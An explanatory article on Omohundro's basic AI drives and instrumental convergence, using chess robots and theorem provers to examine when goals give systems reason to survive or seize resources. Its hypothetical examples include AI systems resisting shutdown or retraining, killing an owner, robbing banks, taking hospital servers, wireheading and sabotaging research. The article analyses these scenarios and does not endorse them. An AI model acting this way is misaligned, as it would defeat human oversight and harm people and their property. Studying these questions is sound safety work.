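# Basic AI drives in narrow systems: chess programs and theorem provers

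## What are the basic AI drives, and why was a chess robot the example?

The basic AI drives are tendencies that Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, expects in almost any AI system that is good enough at pursuing a goal. Such a system will protect itself, keep others from changing its goal, gather resources, use them efficiently, improve its own design and make copies of itself. Omohundro argues that these tendencies arise without any instinct for them, even if the system's goal has nothing to do with survival or power, because they are useful for nearly every goal.

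Chess programs and theorem provers are a hard test for the idea because few machines look less likely to try to preserve themselves. Both are narrow-domain optimizers, systems that people build or train to score well on one kind of task. A chess program picks moves, and a theorem prover searches for a proof of a mathematical statement. The prover often works with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that mechanically verifies whether a formal proof is valid.

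Omohundro (2008) opens *The Basic AI Drives*, which gave the idea its name, by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answers that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He gave a ten-minute version of the paper at a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008, and the transcript appeared as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. Ron Arkin had ended his talk there, on the ethics of military robots, by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could do harm too.

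Eight years later, Omohundro (2016) explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had picked the goal of playing good chess because it is simple to understand and seems harmless. The choice matters to the argument because a reader could blame harm done by a military robot on the robot's purpose, whereas harm done by a chess robot must come from the way it pursues its goal.

### Goals, utility and reward

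A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps reach a final goal. For a chess player who cares only about winning, capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, and a good player drops it when sacrificing material wins faster.

Omohundro's argument uses the economist's way of writing goals down. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is to the system. Within a single game the numbers might be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Since a player seldom knows what a move will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the move's expected utility:

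EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. A sharp move with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss has an expected utility of 0.65. A quiet move with chances of 30%, 60% and 10% has 0.60, so the player picks the sharp one.

People often confuse reward with what a system values. A reward is the number that a training process gives a system for what it did, and the process uses it to strengthen or weaken that behaviour. Training usually consists of episodes, which are self-contained attempts at a task. Once an episode ends, its reward can no longer change. In chess, an episode is normally one game. Omohundro's argument is about how a system chooses its actions, and a program that received +1 for every win in training may or may not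 choose its actions as though it valued wins.

### The argument in four premises

The robot in the argument has a wider utility function than the one for a single game. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes it as rewarding the robot for winning as many games as possible against good players. The outcomes that it ranks are therefore whole futures. Omohundro does not number his premises, but four carry the argument:

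1. The system has a goal about the world. The robot's utility function counts the games it wins from now on, however many there are, and takes in more than the position on the board.
2. The system predicts the effects of its actions. It has a world model, an internal means of predicting what follows from what it does, and the model covers the robot's own plug, its owner and the computer it runs on.
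3. The system can act on its own situation. Its action space, the full set of outputs it can choose among, contains more than chess moves: it might block a hand, send a message, spend money or edit its own code.
4. The system picks whatever best serves the goal, which is to say the action with the highest expected utility.

Some invented figures show how these combine. Suppose the robot wins six games a day and its owner is about to unplug it for good. If it does nothing, it wins no more games, so the expected utility is 0. If it tries to block the owner and has an even chance of gaining another hundred days, the expected utility is 0.5 × 600, or 300 wins. Even with a one in a hundred chance of success, the expected utility is 6 wins, which is still better than doing nothing. Survival becomes an instrumental goal because the robot can win more games if it keeps running, even though nobody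 programmed it to want to survive.

The result depends on the chess robot's utility function having no penalty for obstructing its owner. A large enough penalty would reverse it. Omohundro chose the word "drive" with this in mind. The abstract he posted with *The Basic AI Drives* before its publication (Omohundro, 2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is about default behavior, so a goal-pursuing machine that lets people switch it off does not refute the claim if its designers gave it a reason to. A critic has to either find a capable system that lacks the tendency even though nobody removed it, or deny that a given system meets the premises. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) takes the second approach, objecting that a chess algorithm never leaves its search space.

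The last of the four premises is the hardest for a real machine to meet, since plenty of software follows rules without comparing futures. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro bases this premise on the expected utility theorem, a foundational result in microeconomics that began with John von Neumann in the 1940s. As he states it, an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility under some utility function and some set of probabilities, or others can exploit it. He gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting time and fuel, and never ends up better off by their own standards.

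Competition and natural selection work against such inconsistencies only where someone is already exploiting them. Omohundro argues that a machine that examines and rewrites its own design would look for every possible weakness and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix, coming ever closer to the economist's rational agent. He also argues in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the article from which he took the chess excerpt, that military and economic pressures will lead designers to build approximately rational systems in the first place.

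That is why he thinks the architecture makes no difference. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he told the Memphis audience that he did not care whether its builders used neural networks, production systems (programs made of if-then rules), genetic algorithms or theorem provers. He was referring to theorem provers as a way to build a goal-pursuing machine. But whether a prover whose own task is to find proofs satisfies the premises depends on its goal, world model and action space.

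The theorem gives less support than the talk suggests, because it concerns whether preferences are consistent and doesn't restrict what they are about. A player that cares only about the result of the current game can be consistent, so the premise that the goal is about the wider world needs a separate argument. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast. It classes his thesis, which relies on philosophical and mathematical arguments, as a "metastatement", a claim about AI designs in general. Omohundro's chess robot is a thought experiment, not a machine he built and observed.

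### The drives, one at a time

On Omohundro's account, if the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it gains a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Self-protection also gives it reason to harden its body, store its data redundantly with error detection, spread that data over several places because damage is usually local, and guard against intruders and deceivers.

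Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of the system. If someone tries to change the robot's utility function so that it plays checkers too, the robot evaluates the change by its current utility function, which gives no value to checkers wins. With the figures above, splitting a hundred days evenly between the two games would yield 300 chess wins instead of 600. So the robot resists, even though the new goal is as harmless as the old one and the robot would accept it once its utility function had changed.

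Omohundro allows exceptions in which a system would change its own utility function. The talk lists three, all of which arise because a utility function must be physically stored. A utility function could refer to its own stored value and reward changing it, a case Omohundro calls very obscure. The function could take up so much memory that the system benefits from deleting parts it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its goals and show its opponent the change, because a threat it would really carry out deters better. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman. The 2013 text adds bargains under duress, such as a very poor system accepting payment to promote a marketer's products.

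The next drive is to acquire resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Its utility function contains no term for other people's property, so breaking into computers and robbing banks are just ways of getting both. In the talk, Omohundro lists the general resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Acquiring them early is better because the system can use them for longer and shut others out, and from this he derives a tendency to explore. The drive can also be benign, because a system short of energy has reason to invent better ways of using what is already there, such as solar or fusion power.

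Efficiency is the drive that a chess programmer would welcome. Improving the search algorithm takes time once, and the robot benefits for as long as it runs. Suppose the robot wins six games a day and could raise that to seven by spending a day on improvements instead of playing. Over a hundred days, including the day of work, it would win 693 games instead of 600. With only five days left, it would win 28 instead of 30. Omohundro also describes a resource balance principle, under which a system should divide its resources so that an extra unit of any resource adds the same expected utility wherever the system uses it. If another gigabyte of memory would add more expected wins in opening theory than in endgames, the robot should move memory from endgames to openings until the two gains are equal.

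The robot also has reason to improve its whole design, but to do so cautiously, because a change to its code affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it indefinitely, but so would the harm from a mistake that subtly altered its goal continue indefinitely, as judged by its present goal. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to write out its utility function explicitly if the designers left it implicit in the code. He also expects a capable system to treat restrictions on self-modification as problems to work around.

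A chess robot that copies itself loses less if one copy is destroyed, and it can play more chess. The second benefit depends on how the goal is worded, as Omohundro acknowledges in general terms. If the robot values games won by itself or any of its copies, every copy helps. If it values only games won by its own body, copies don't directly advance its goal, though they may still be useful as helpers. Even when many copies exist, each usually has reason to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

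The list of drives has varied over the years. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, named four, beginning with efficiency and self-preservation. By 2016 he had reduced each drive to a sentence of the same form. The one for survival was that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when turned off, you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this. But the short version is about what a system with that goal *should* do, while the 2008 paper predicts what capable systems *will* do. A real machine will try to stay on for this reason only if it has the goal, sees that it can't play chess when turned off, and is able to act on that.

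### Games won and the win counter

Everything so far assumes that the robot values winning games. In the talk, Omohundro points out that a designer could easily, by accident, build one that values something else. The robot will have a register, a small piece of memory, that records how many games it has won. If its utility function depends on the number in the register, the robot can increase that number faster by writing a bigger one directly than by playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains, which refused food and sex and kept pressing the button that stimulated them. AI researchers call the machine version wireheading.

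His remedy is to define the utility function in terms of what the designer wants to happen in the world. A robot that values actual victories gains nothing from a false entry in the register. A false entry can even harm the robot if it relies on the register to learn which openings work, so it has reason to keep its records accurate. The abstract of the 2008 paper accordingly lists protecting "utility measurement systems from corruption" among the things almost all systems will do.

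Losing interest in chess does not make the counter-valuing robot safe. If its utility depends on what the register holds from now on, resetting the register or cutting the power lowers that utility, so this robot has the same reason to guard its plug as the first one. The two robots would spend their time differently but might be equally hard to switch off. Designers who train a system with reward face a related worry called reward hacking, in which the system earns the reward in a way they did not intend.

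### The Riemann hypothesis machine

A similar example about mathematics is older than Omohundro's paper. In it, a machine tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the search. AI writers usually credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, but the credit is second-hand. The Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea, in a slightly different phrasing, "possibly originates" with Minsky, and it refers readers to a text by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the details.

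Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is the earliest dated source to which the scenario can safely be traced. In his version, the machine exterminates humanity while turning all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. He introduces it as an example of one of the failures people most often asked him about, so people were evidently worried about it before he published in June 2001.

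Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, the machine seeks a proof only as a means of helping the people who asked for it, but fails to look far enough ahead to predict that its plan would kill them. He thought this became less likely as machines became more intelligent, and he expected that if such mistakes were a serious problem, harmless examples would appear in the laboratory first. In the second, someone makes the proof a final goal of the machine, perhaps its only one. A mathematician wants a proof for the sake of other goals, needs someone alive to read it, and would not sacrifice six billion lives for it. None of that context carries over when the person's instrumental goal becomes the machine's final goal.

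The mechanism in that second case is the same as in Omohundro's chess robot, but the two men differ over how easily someone would give a machine such a goal. Yudkowsky wrote that it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and total recklessness. Omohundro treats a bare goal like winning chess games as something a well-meaning designer might write down without further thought.

### Bostrom's restatement

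The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the form in which most later writers discuss it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that examines the thesis using decision theory, J. Dmitri Gallow gives self-preservation, desire preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition as examples of these goals. His examples are close to Omohundro's list, except that they leave out copying.

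Bostrom credits Omohundro's papers as pioneering but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. The comparison fits the chess robot well, because the robot would resist being unplugged only as long as doing so helped it win.

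His wording is also more guarded than Omohundro's. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a system that is strong at chess and weak at everything else does not automatically count as intelligent. For software agents, he ranks preserving the final goal above survival, because when a program can copy itself exactly, it doesn't matter which copy keeps running as long as the goal survives. His argument for self-preservation starts from the condition that the agent's final goal extends "some way into the future", which Omohundro's chess robot example assumes without stating.

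## When does a goal give a system reason to survive and gather resources?

Bostrom's condition that the goal must reach some way into the future is only part of the answer. Whether the chess robot has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off also depends on how its utility function scores a future in which it plays no more chess, even if the robot meets every other premise of Omohundro's argument. Likewise, computers and money are worth having only if they can change the score.

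### One robot, several ways of keeping score

Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games, winning 90% and losing the rest, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off before the first one. The robot can remove this risk by spending time that would otherwise go into 20 games. If its utility is its total number of wins, accepting the risk has an expected utility of 0.5 × 900 = 450, while preventing the shutdown has an expected utility of 0.9 × 980 = 882. Prevention remains the better choice as long as it takes up fewer than 500 games.

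Now suppose the robot values the fraction of its games that it wins. It usually wins 90% of them, and has won 900 of the 1,000 it has played so far. Its expected fraction is 90% whether or not it keeps playing, so it gains nothing by surviving. If it had won 950 of those games, playing another 1,000 at its usual rate would lower its expected fraction to 92.5%, so it would do better to be switched off. If it had won only 800, playing another 1,000 would raise its expected fraction to 85%, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

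A third robot scores -1 for a loss, 0 for a win and 0 for being off. It expects to lose 100 of its next 1,000 games, so its expected score is -100 if it plays them and 0 if it is switched off. If there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off, its expected score is -50, so it would give something up to make sure that its owner did.

When utility adds up game by game, one comparison settles the matter. Let *p* be the probability of winning a game, W the utility of a win, L the utility of a loss, and Z the utility of a game that never takes place because the robot is off. Playing one more game is better than being off when:

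p × W + (1 − p) × L > Z

A designer might well give a chess robot a utility of +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for being off. If the robot wins 90% of its games, each game is worth 0.8 on average, so it has a reason to stay on. Against opponents who beat it more than half the time, each game has negative expected value, and the same utility function gives it a reason to turn itself off.

Even a capped goal can give a system reason to survive and gather resources. Suppose the robot gets a utility of 1 if it wins at least one more game, and 0 otherwise. Accepting the risk of shutdown gives it a 50% chance of success, while preventing the shutdown makes success practically certain. Once the robot is sure it has won, survival adds nothing more. If it isn't sure, it can always use more time and equipment to check. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the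 example of an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room. Such an AI might consume a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work.

A short horizon limits the incentive to survive. If a chess program's utility depends only on the result of the current game, a shutdown during the game can deprive it of at most one win, and a shutdown after the game doesn't affect its utility.

### The zero point

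The robot that counts wins scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Subtracting 1 from both gives the scale for the robot that counts losses, where a win is 0 and a loss is -1. The two scales rank every result identically in a match of fixed length. The robots have different preferences about shutdown because the designer subtracted 1 only from games played, not from games missed. If each missed game also scored -1, the robot that counts losses would prefer to keep playing too. With 1,000 games left and 100 expected losses, it would score -100 for playing on and -1,000 for being off.

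In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, but these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, since a dead agent observes nothing. They show that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that gave a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody specified that value.

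Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some alternative has positive value. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between -1 and 0 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. In standard reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, such a shift leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

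Martin and colleagues also found that as AIXI learns, its estimate of the chance of death along the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance, because it survived to make every one of its observations. It may still consider death likely if it leaves that path. These agents are incomputable, and they warn that real ones may behave differently. Even so, the lesson about the zero point applies to any designer who sets a robot's rewards for playing without considering what it receives for not playing.

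### Tracing the path from decision to utility

A causal diagram can help show, without any numbers, whether a goal gives a system reason to survive or gather resources. In such a diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the work on death, published a test based on these diagrams with other co-authors in 2021. Under this test, a system can have a control incentive over something, meaning a reason to influence it because doing so raises the system's utility, only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to the utility.

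A robot that counts all its future wins has a reason to stay plugged in if its decisions can affect the plug, because staying plugged in affects how many games it plays and therefore its total wins. If a robot values only today's game, it has no such reason to protect tomorrow's power supply. It may be able to affect that supply, which will affect tomorrow's games, but those games don't count toward its utility. A system also lacks this reason if none of its outputs can affect whether it stays plugged in, even if it values future wins.

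The same test applies to resources. The chess robot has reason to seek extra computing time if its decisions can obtain that time, the time improves its play, and better play raises its utility.

A complete path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the diagram leaves out the quantities. The robot that values its win fraction has a complete path, since the number of games it plays can change that fraction. But if it has won 90% of its past games and would win 90% of future ones, it gains nothing by staying on. The test is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out.

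### When other people's resources are worth taking

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked the corresponding question about resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it holds determine which actions are available. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent always finds the best strategy its resources allow.

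"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" examines whether an agent would leave alone a region that it does not care about. The answer depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a course of action there that yields resources and never leaves the agent with less than it put in. If a cheap lunch exists and does not interfere with the agent's plans elsewhere, at least one of the agent's best strategies exploits the region. If the resources from the region would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best strategies exploit the region.

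A system that cares only mildly about a region will usually still take its resources. Suppose the chess robot can win 900 games on its own computer and 950 if it also takes over a hospital's servers, with no net loss to itself. If it does not care about the hospital, it takes the servers. If it values leaving them alone at up to 40 wins, it still takes them, because it gains 50. The theorem stops applying only when the robot values leaving the servers alone at 50 wins or more.

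Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate resource gathering with a toy world made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and destroys the bit, or use one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. If it gives a region no weight, it burns every bit there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to flip. If it gives the region some weight, it burns or flips all the 0s there, except possibly one. In both cases, it acts without regard to how anyone living in the region wants the bits arranged.

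Several writers had argued that powerful systems would prefer to trade. Mark Waser held that cooperation is itself useful for almost any goal, and J. Storrs Hall that such systems would behave ethically to reap the gains from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent trades when trade gains it the most. A chess robot will rent computing time if renting takes fewer resources than stealing. But it will steal if that becomes the better option, and a system much more powerful than the people it deals with may find that taking uses fewer resources than trading. The physicist Frank Tipler expected powerful agents to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a richer supply elsewhere gives the agent no reason to skip a nearer one that still yields more than it takes to gather.

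Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model is more or less omniscient, and that the model cannot show when an agent with limited foresight would begin to behave this way. The model also barely addresses survival. Every strategy ends with the agent halting, and they could represent its death only crudely, as a condition in which its actions no longer have any effect.

### How many goals favour staying on

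The results so far assume a particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what share of all possible goals would make an agent stay switched on. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent takes actions to move among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They studied optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that earn the most reward possible.

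For example, an agent can either let its owner shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three other permanent outcomes. These four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways. Shutdown ranks first in 6 of them, so an agent that chooses by final outcome stays on in the other 18, or three quarters of the rankings.

If an agent can either shut down or stay on to reach A, B or C, most reward functions favour staying on because of a symmetry. When a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, B or C gives a function that favours staying on. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that symmetries of this kind are enough to make most reward functions favour keeping options open, and that these symmetries exist in many environments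 where the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

Their measure of power rests on the same idea. A state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for being in *s* already, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The on state, with A, B and C still available, has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

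The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. At a discount rate of 0, it considers only the reward of the next state. If every state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, the state after shutdown is as likely to be better as the state after staying on, so the probability that the agent prefers to stay on falls from three in four to one in two.

"Most reward functions" does not mean "most AI systems", because people choose a chess robot's goal rather than picking it at random. The robot that scores -1 for a loss is an ordinary machine whose reward function is in the minority. The size of the majority also depends on how the diagram divides up the outcomes. Splitting A, B and C into nine finer outcomes would raise it from three in four to nine in ten.

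An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work on the same theory, contains a counterexample in which such an action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the alternative for two thirds. Similarly, suppose a long road leads to all three towns in a valley and a short road leads to only two of them. The long road keeps more options open, but a driver who wants to arrive soon takes it only if the third town is the favourite, which happens a third of the time if each town is equally likely to be the favourite.

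### From optimal agents to trained ones

Training does not produce optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend their theory to the policies that real systems learn. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered many ways of making decisions, including choosing at random and learning from experience, and found that a broad property called retargetability is enough for a tendency to seek power. Roughly, a decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings can direct it toward different outcomes. They applied the idea to policies that an agent might learn in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result still describes a tendency across many settings of a process, so it does not establish what any single trained system will do.

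Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theory to include the effect of training. They define a training-compatible goal set, the set of goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown. The result is mathematical, and they did not observe a trained system behaving this way.

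Training might not determine whether a chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose a robot is trained only on matches of 100 games and is never switched off during a match. Winning many games, winning a high fraction of games and having few losses all rank these matches in the same order, so the robot's success in training doesn't show which of them it has come to value. The difference appears only when someone tries to switch it off. A robot that values total wins resists, one that wants to minimize losses helps, and one that values its win fraction decides based on its record so far. Predicting which reaction is likely requires an assumption about which goals training tends to produce, and the rewards alone do not settle that.

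### Thornley's theorems about a shutdown button

The philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, avoids that question by starting with an already trained agent and asking what its preferences imply. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems show how hard it is to meet all these conditions together. They do not require the agent to be optimal, and not all of them require it to have a utility function.

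In the first theorem's setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. These choices differ only in how likely they make a press. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that it prefers better chances of getting what it prefers, and that its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. He also assumes that its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available, that it treats prospects as equal if they differ only in how they divide probability among outcomes it is indifferent between, and that it has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed.

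The robot that counts losses falls into the second group, which Thornley also considers a failure. A machine that manipulates its owner into switching it off has taken control of the button as much as one that hides it. Such a machine is also little use for playing chess.

Thornley's next theorem shows that an agent can only rarely be indifferent about the shutdown button if its preferences are also complete, meaning that it can compare any two prospects. In his example, an agent whose task is to discover facts prefers five facts to four, four to three and so on down to none, both in short runs that end early and in long ones. If it is indifferent between a short run with five facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to that same short run. Each of the six short runs can therefore tie with at most one of the six long runs, so the agent has a preference about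 when it shuts down in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. Similarly, the chess robot that values its win fraction is indifferent about shutdown only when its past record exactly matches its prospects.

Thornley's last theorem proves that a patient agent, one that will give up something now for a larger benefit later, will in some cases also give up something now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down right after today's work and shutting down after another day in which it discovers nothing. Then it is willing to forgo today's 50 facts if that keeps it running long enough to discover tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more. Thornley regards patience as part of being useful, because an agent that cared only about its next step would seem to flail about.

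Thornley's case for that last point is weaker for a narrow-domain optimizer. Good chess requires patience until the end of the game and good judgement about positions within it, but a player can be superb without giving any weight to later games. The theorem still applies within a game, but there the player can lose at most one result by shutting down. Thornley's example of an agent that people can safely shut down is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no representation of people shutting it down and no way to prevent it, whereas his theorems are about agents that can interfere. He has also begun to explore training agents with incomplete preferences, which would remove one of the assumptions behind his results on neutrality and cost.

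### Random goals and chosen goals

Gallow doubts that the instrumental convergence thesis is as strong as its supporters think. He considers an agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices become more likely as a result. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Gallow finds only biases towards preserving the agent's desires and towards choices that give it more options later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, and he would not give better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival.

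That seems to contradict the three-in-four result, but the disagreement may come from different ways of counting outcomes. The small example treats shutdown as a single outcome. Yet the world goes on after a robot is off, and a robot with random desires might care about what happens then, such as who wins the next world championship. If three outcomes are possible after shutdown and three if it stays on, half of all random rankings favour each side. But a robot that counts only its own wins gives the same score to every future in which it is off, so for that robot shutdown is a single outcome.

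Clark replies to Gallow that we don't need to consider randomly drawn goals to assess a particular one. If an agent must keep operating for a while to reach its goal, shutting it down sooner makes success less likely, whatever other goals it might have had. He cites the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which describes a chess machine that blackmails its opponent or hijacks extra computing power. It presents this behaviour as the logical result of making winning the machine's sole objective.

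This reply works for the robot that values total wins, but it would fail for the one that counts losses. Clark restricts it to agents that treat their goal as settled, meaning they do not expect a human override to correct the goal or their mistakes in pursuing it. An agent unsure what people want might do better by letting them intervene. He also concedes that the argument does not show how strong the incentive is. In his words, "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The robot in the 1,000-game example will not give up 20 games to prevent a shutdown if the risk is only one in a hundred, because it would lose 18 expected wins to save 9.

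In 2025 the philosopher Christian Tarsney defended a position between the two. He agreed that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argued that one often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis then predicts little about an ordinary choice, such as a chess robot's choice between more memory and a better opening book. Tarsney thought the thesis more informative for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such an agent could achieve almost any goal. It would support a much firmer prediction if the robot could take control of every computer on Earth.

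### Would a capable system want to improve itself?

Salib accepts the general case for instrumental convergence but argues that it counts against one of the drives, self-improvement. People worry that a more capable AI might not share their goals. Salib argues that an AI that could build a more capable successor, or rewrite itself, would have the same reason to worry. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to check its changes carefully, but Salib thinks many systems would refuse to make them at all.

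An AI could give its successor an exact copy of the program that scored its own performance in training, but the successor might still not share its values. Salib points out that what a system comes to value in training can differ from what the training rewarded. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were always more chests than keys. When they later put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were worthless. A chess robot could have a similar problem. If training to win had led it to value capturing queens, a successor trained the same way might value something else entirely, and the robot could not copy a preference that it could not locate in its own network.

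A system could gain three abilities in any order: improving itself, recognizing this danger, and ensuring that the improved version shares its goals. Salib considers all six orders and thinks the most likely is that recognizing the danger comes first and ensuring shared goals comes last. A system that developed in this order would wait to improve itself until it could do so safely. He predicts that progress would level off at about the human level, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

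Salib's argument leaves most of the drive to gather resources intact. He treats better hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement, though he allows that a very large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. Much of what a chess robot would want is hardware, and it could use a faster computer without changing its goal. He considers copying riskier, because an exact copy of a robot that values only its own wins would compete with it for computing time.

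A system that declined to improve itself would not necessarily be easier to control, either. Salib suggests that such systems might sabotage human research to stop people from building better ones, partly because people tend to stop running obsolete models. A robot that resisted an upgrade for this reason would have a weaker drive to improve itself but a stronger drive to protect itself and its goal. All of this applies only to systems that have some model of their own goals. Salib sets aside narrow systems without one, which people could still use to improve AI.

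## Do chess programs have any of these drives?

Ordinary chess programs are among the narrow systems that Salib sets aside, because they have no model of their own goals. They also lack one of a plug, an owner or a spare computer. Within the game, though, they protect their king, capture pieces and gain space because these things help them win, which resembles Omohundro's drives.

Stockfish and AlphaZero are enough to show how this works. Stockfish is free and has thousands of contributors. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both programs and reports a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8.

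### How Stockfish chooses a move

Starting from the position on the board, Stockfish generates its legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those, and so on, building a tree of possible future positions. The tree grows too fast to follow every branch to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and gives each position there a number.

In version 8 this number is a weighted sum of features that people chose by hand, such as material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, pawn structure and king safety:

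v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Here *s* is the position, each φ measures one feature of it, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. If White is a knight ahead, which adds 3 points, but has an exposed king, which subtracts 1.2, the position scores 1.8 for White. The sum can be misleading in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish plays out any unresolved captures and checks before applying it.

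The program then works backwards from these numbers to a move, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program is playing White and can either move a rook or capture a pawn. After the rook move, Black's two replies lead to positions worth 0.3 and 0.5, so the rook move is worth 0.3. After the capture, one of Black's replies leads to a position worth -3, so the capture is worth -3 at best and the program moves the rook. It doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to the capture, because none of them could make the capture better than the rook move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the program look much further ahead.

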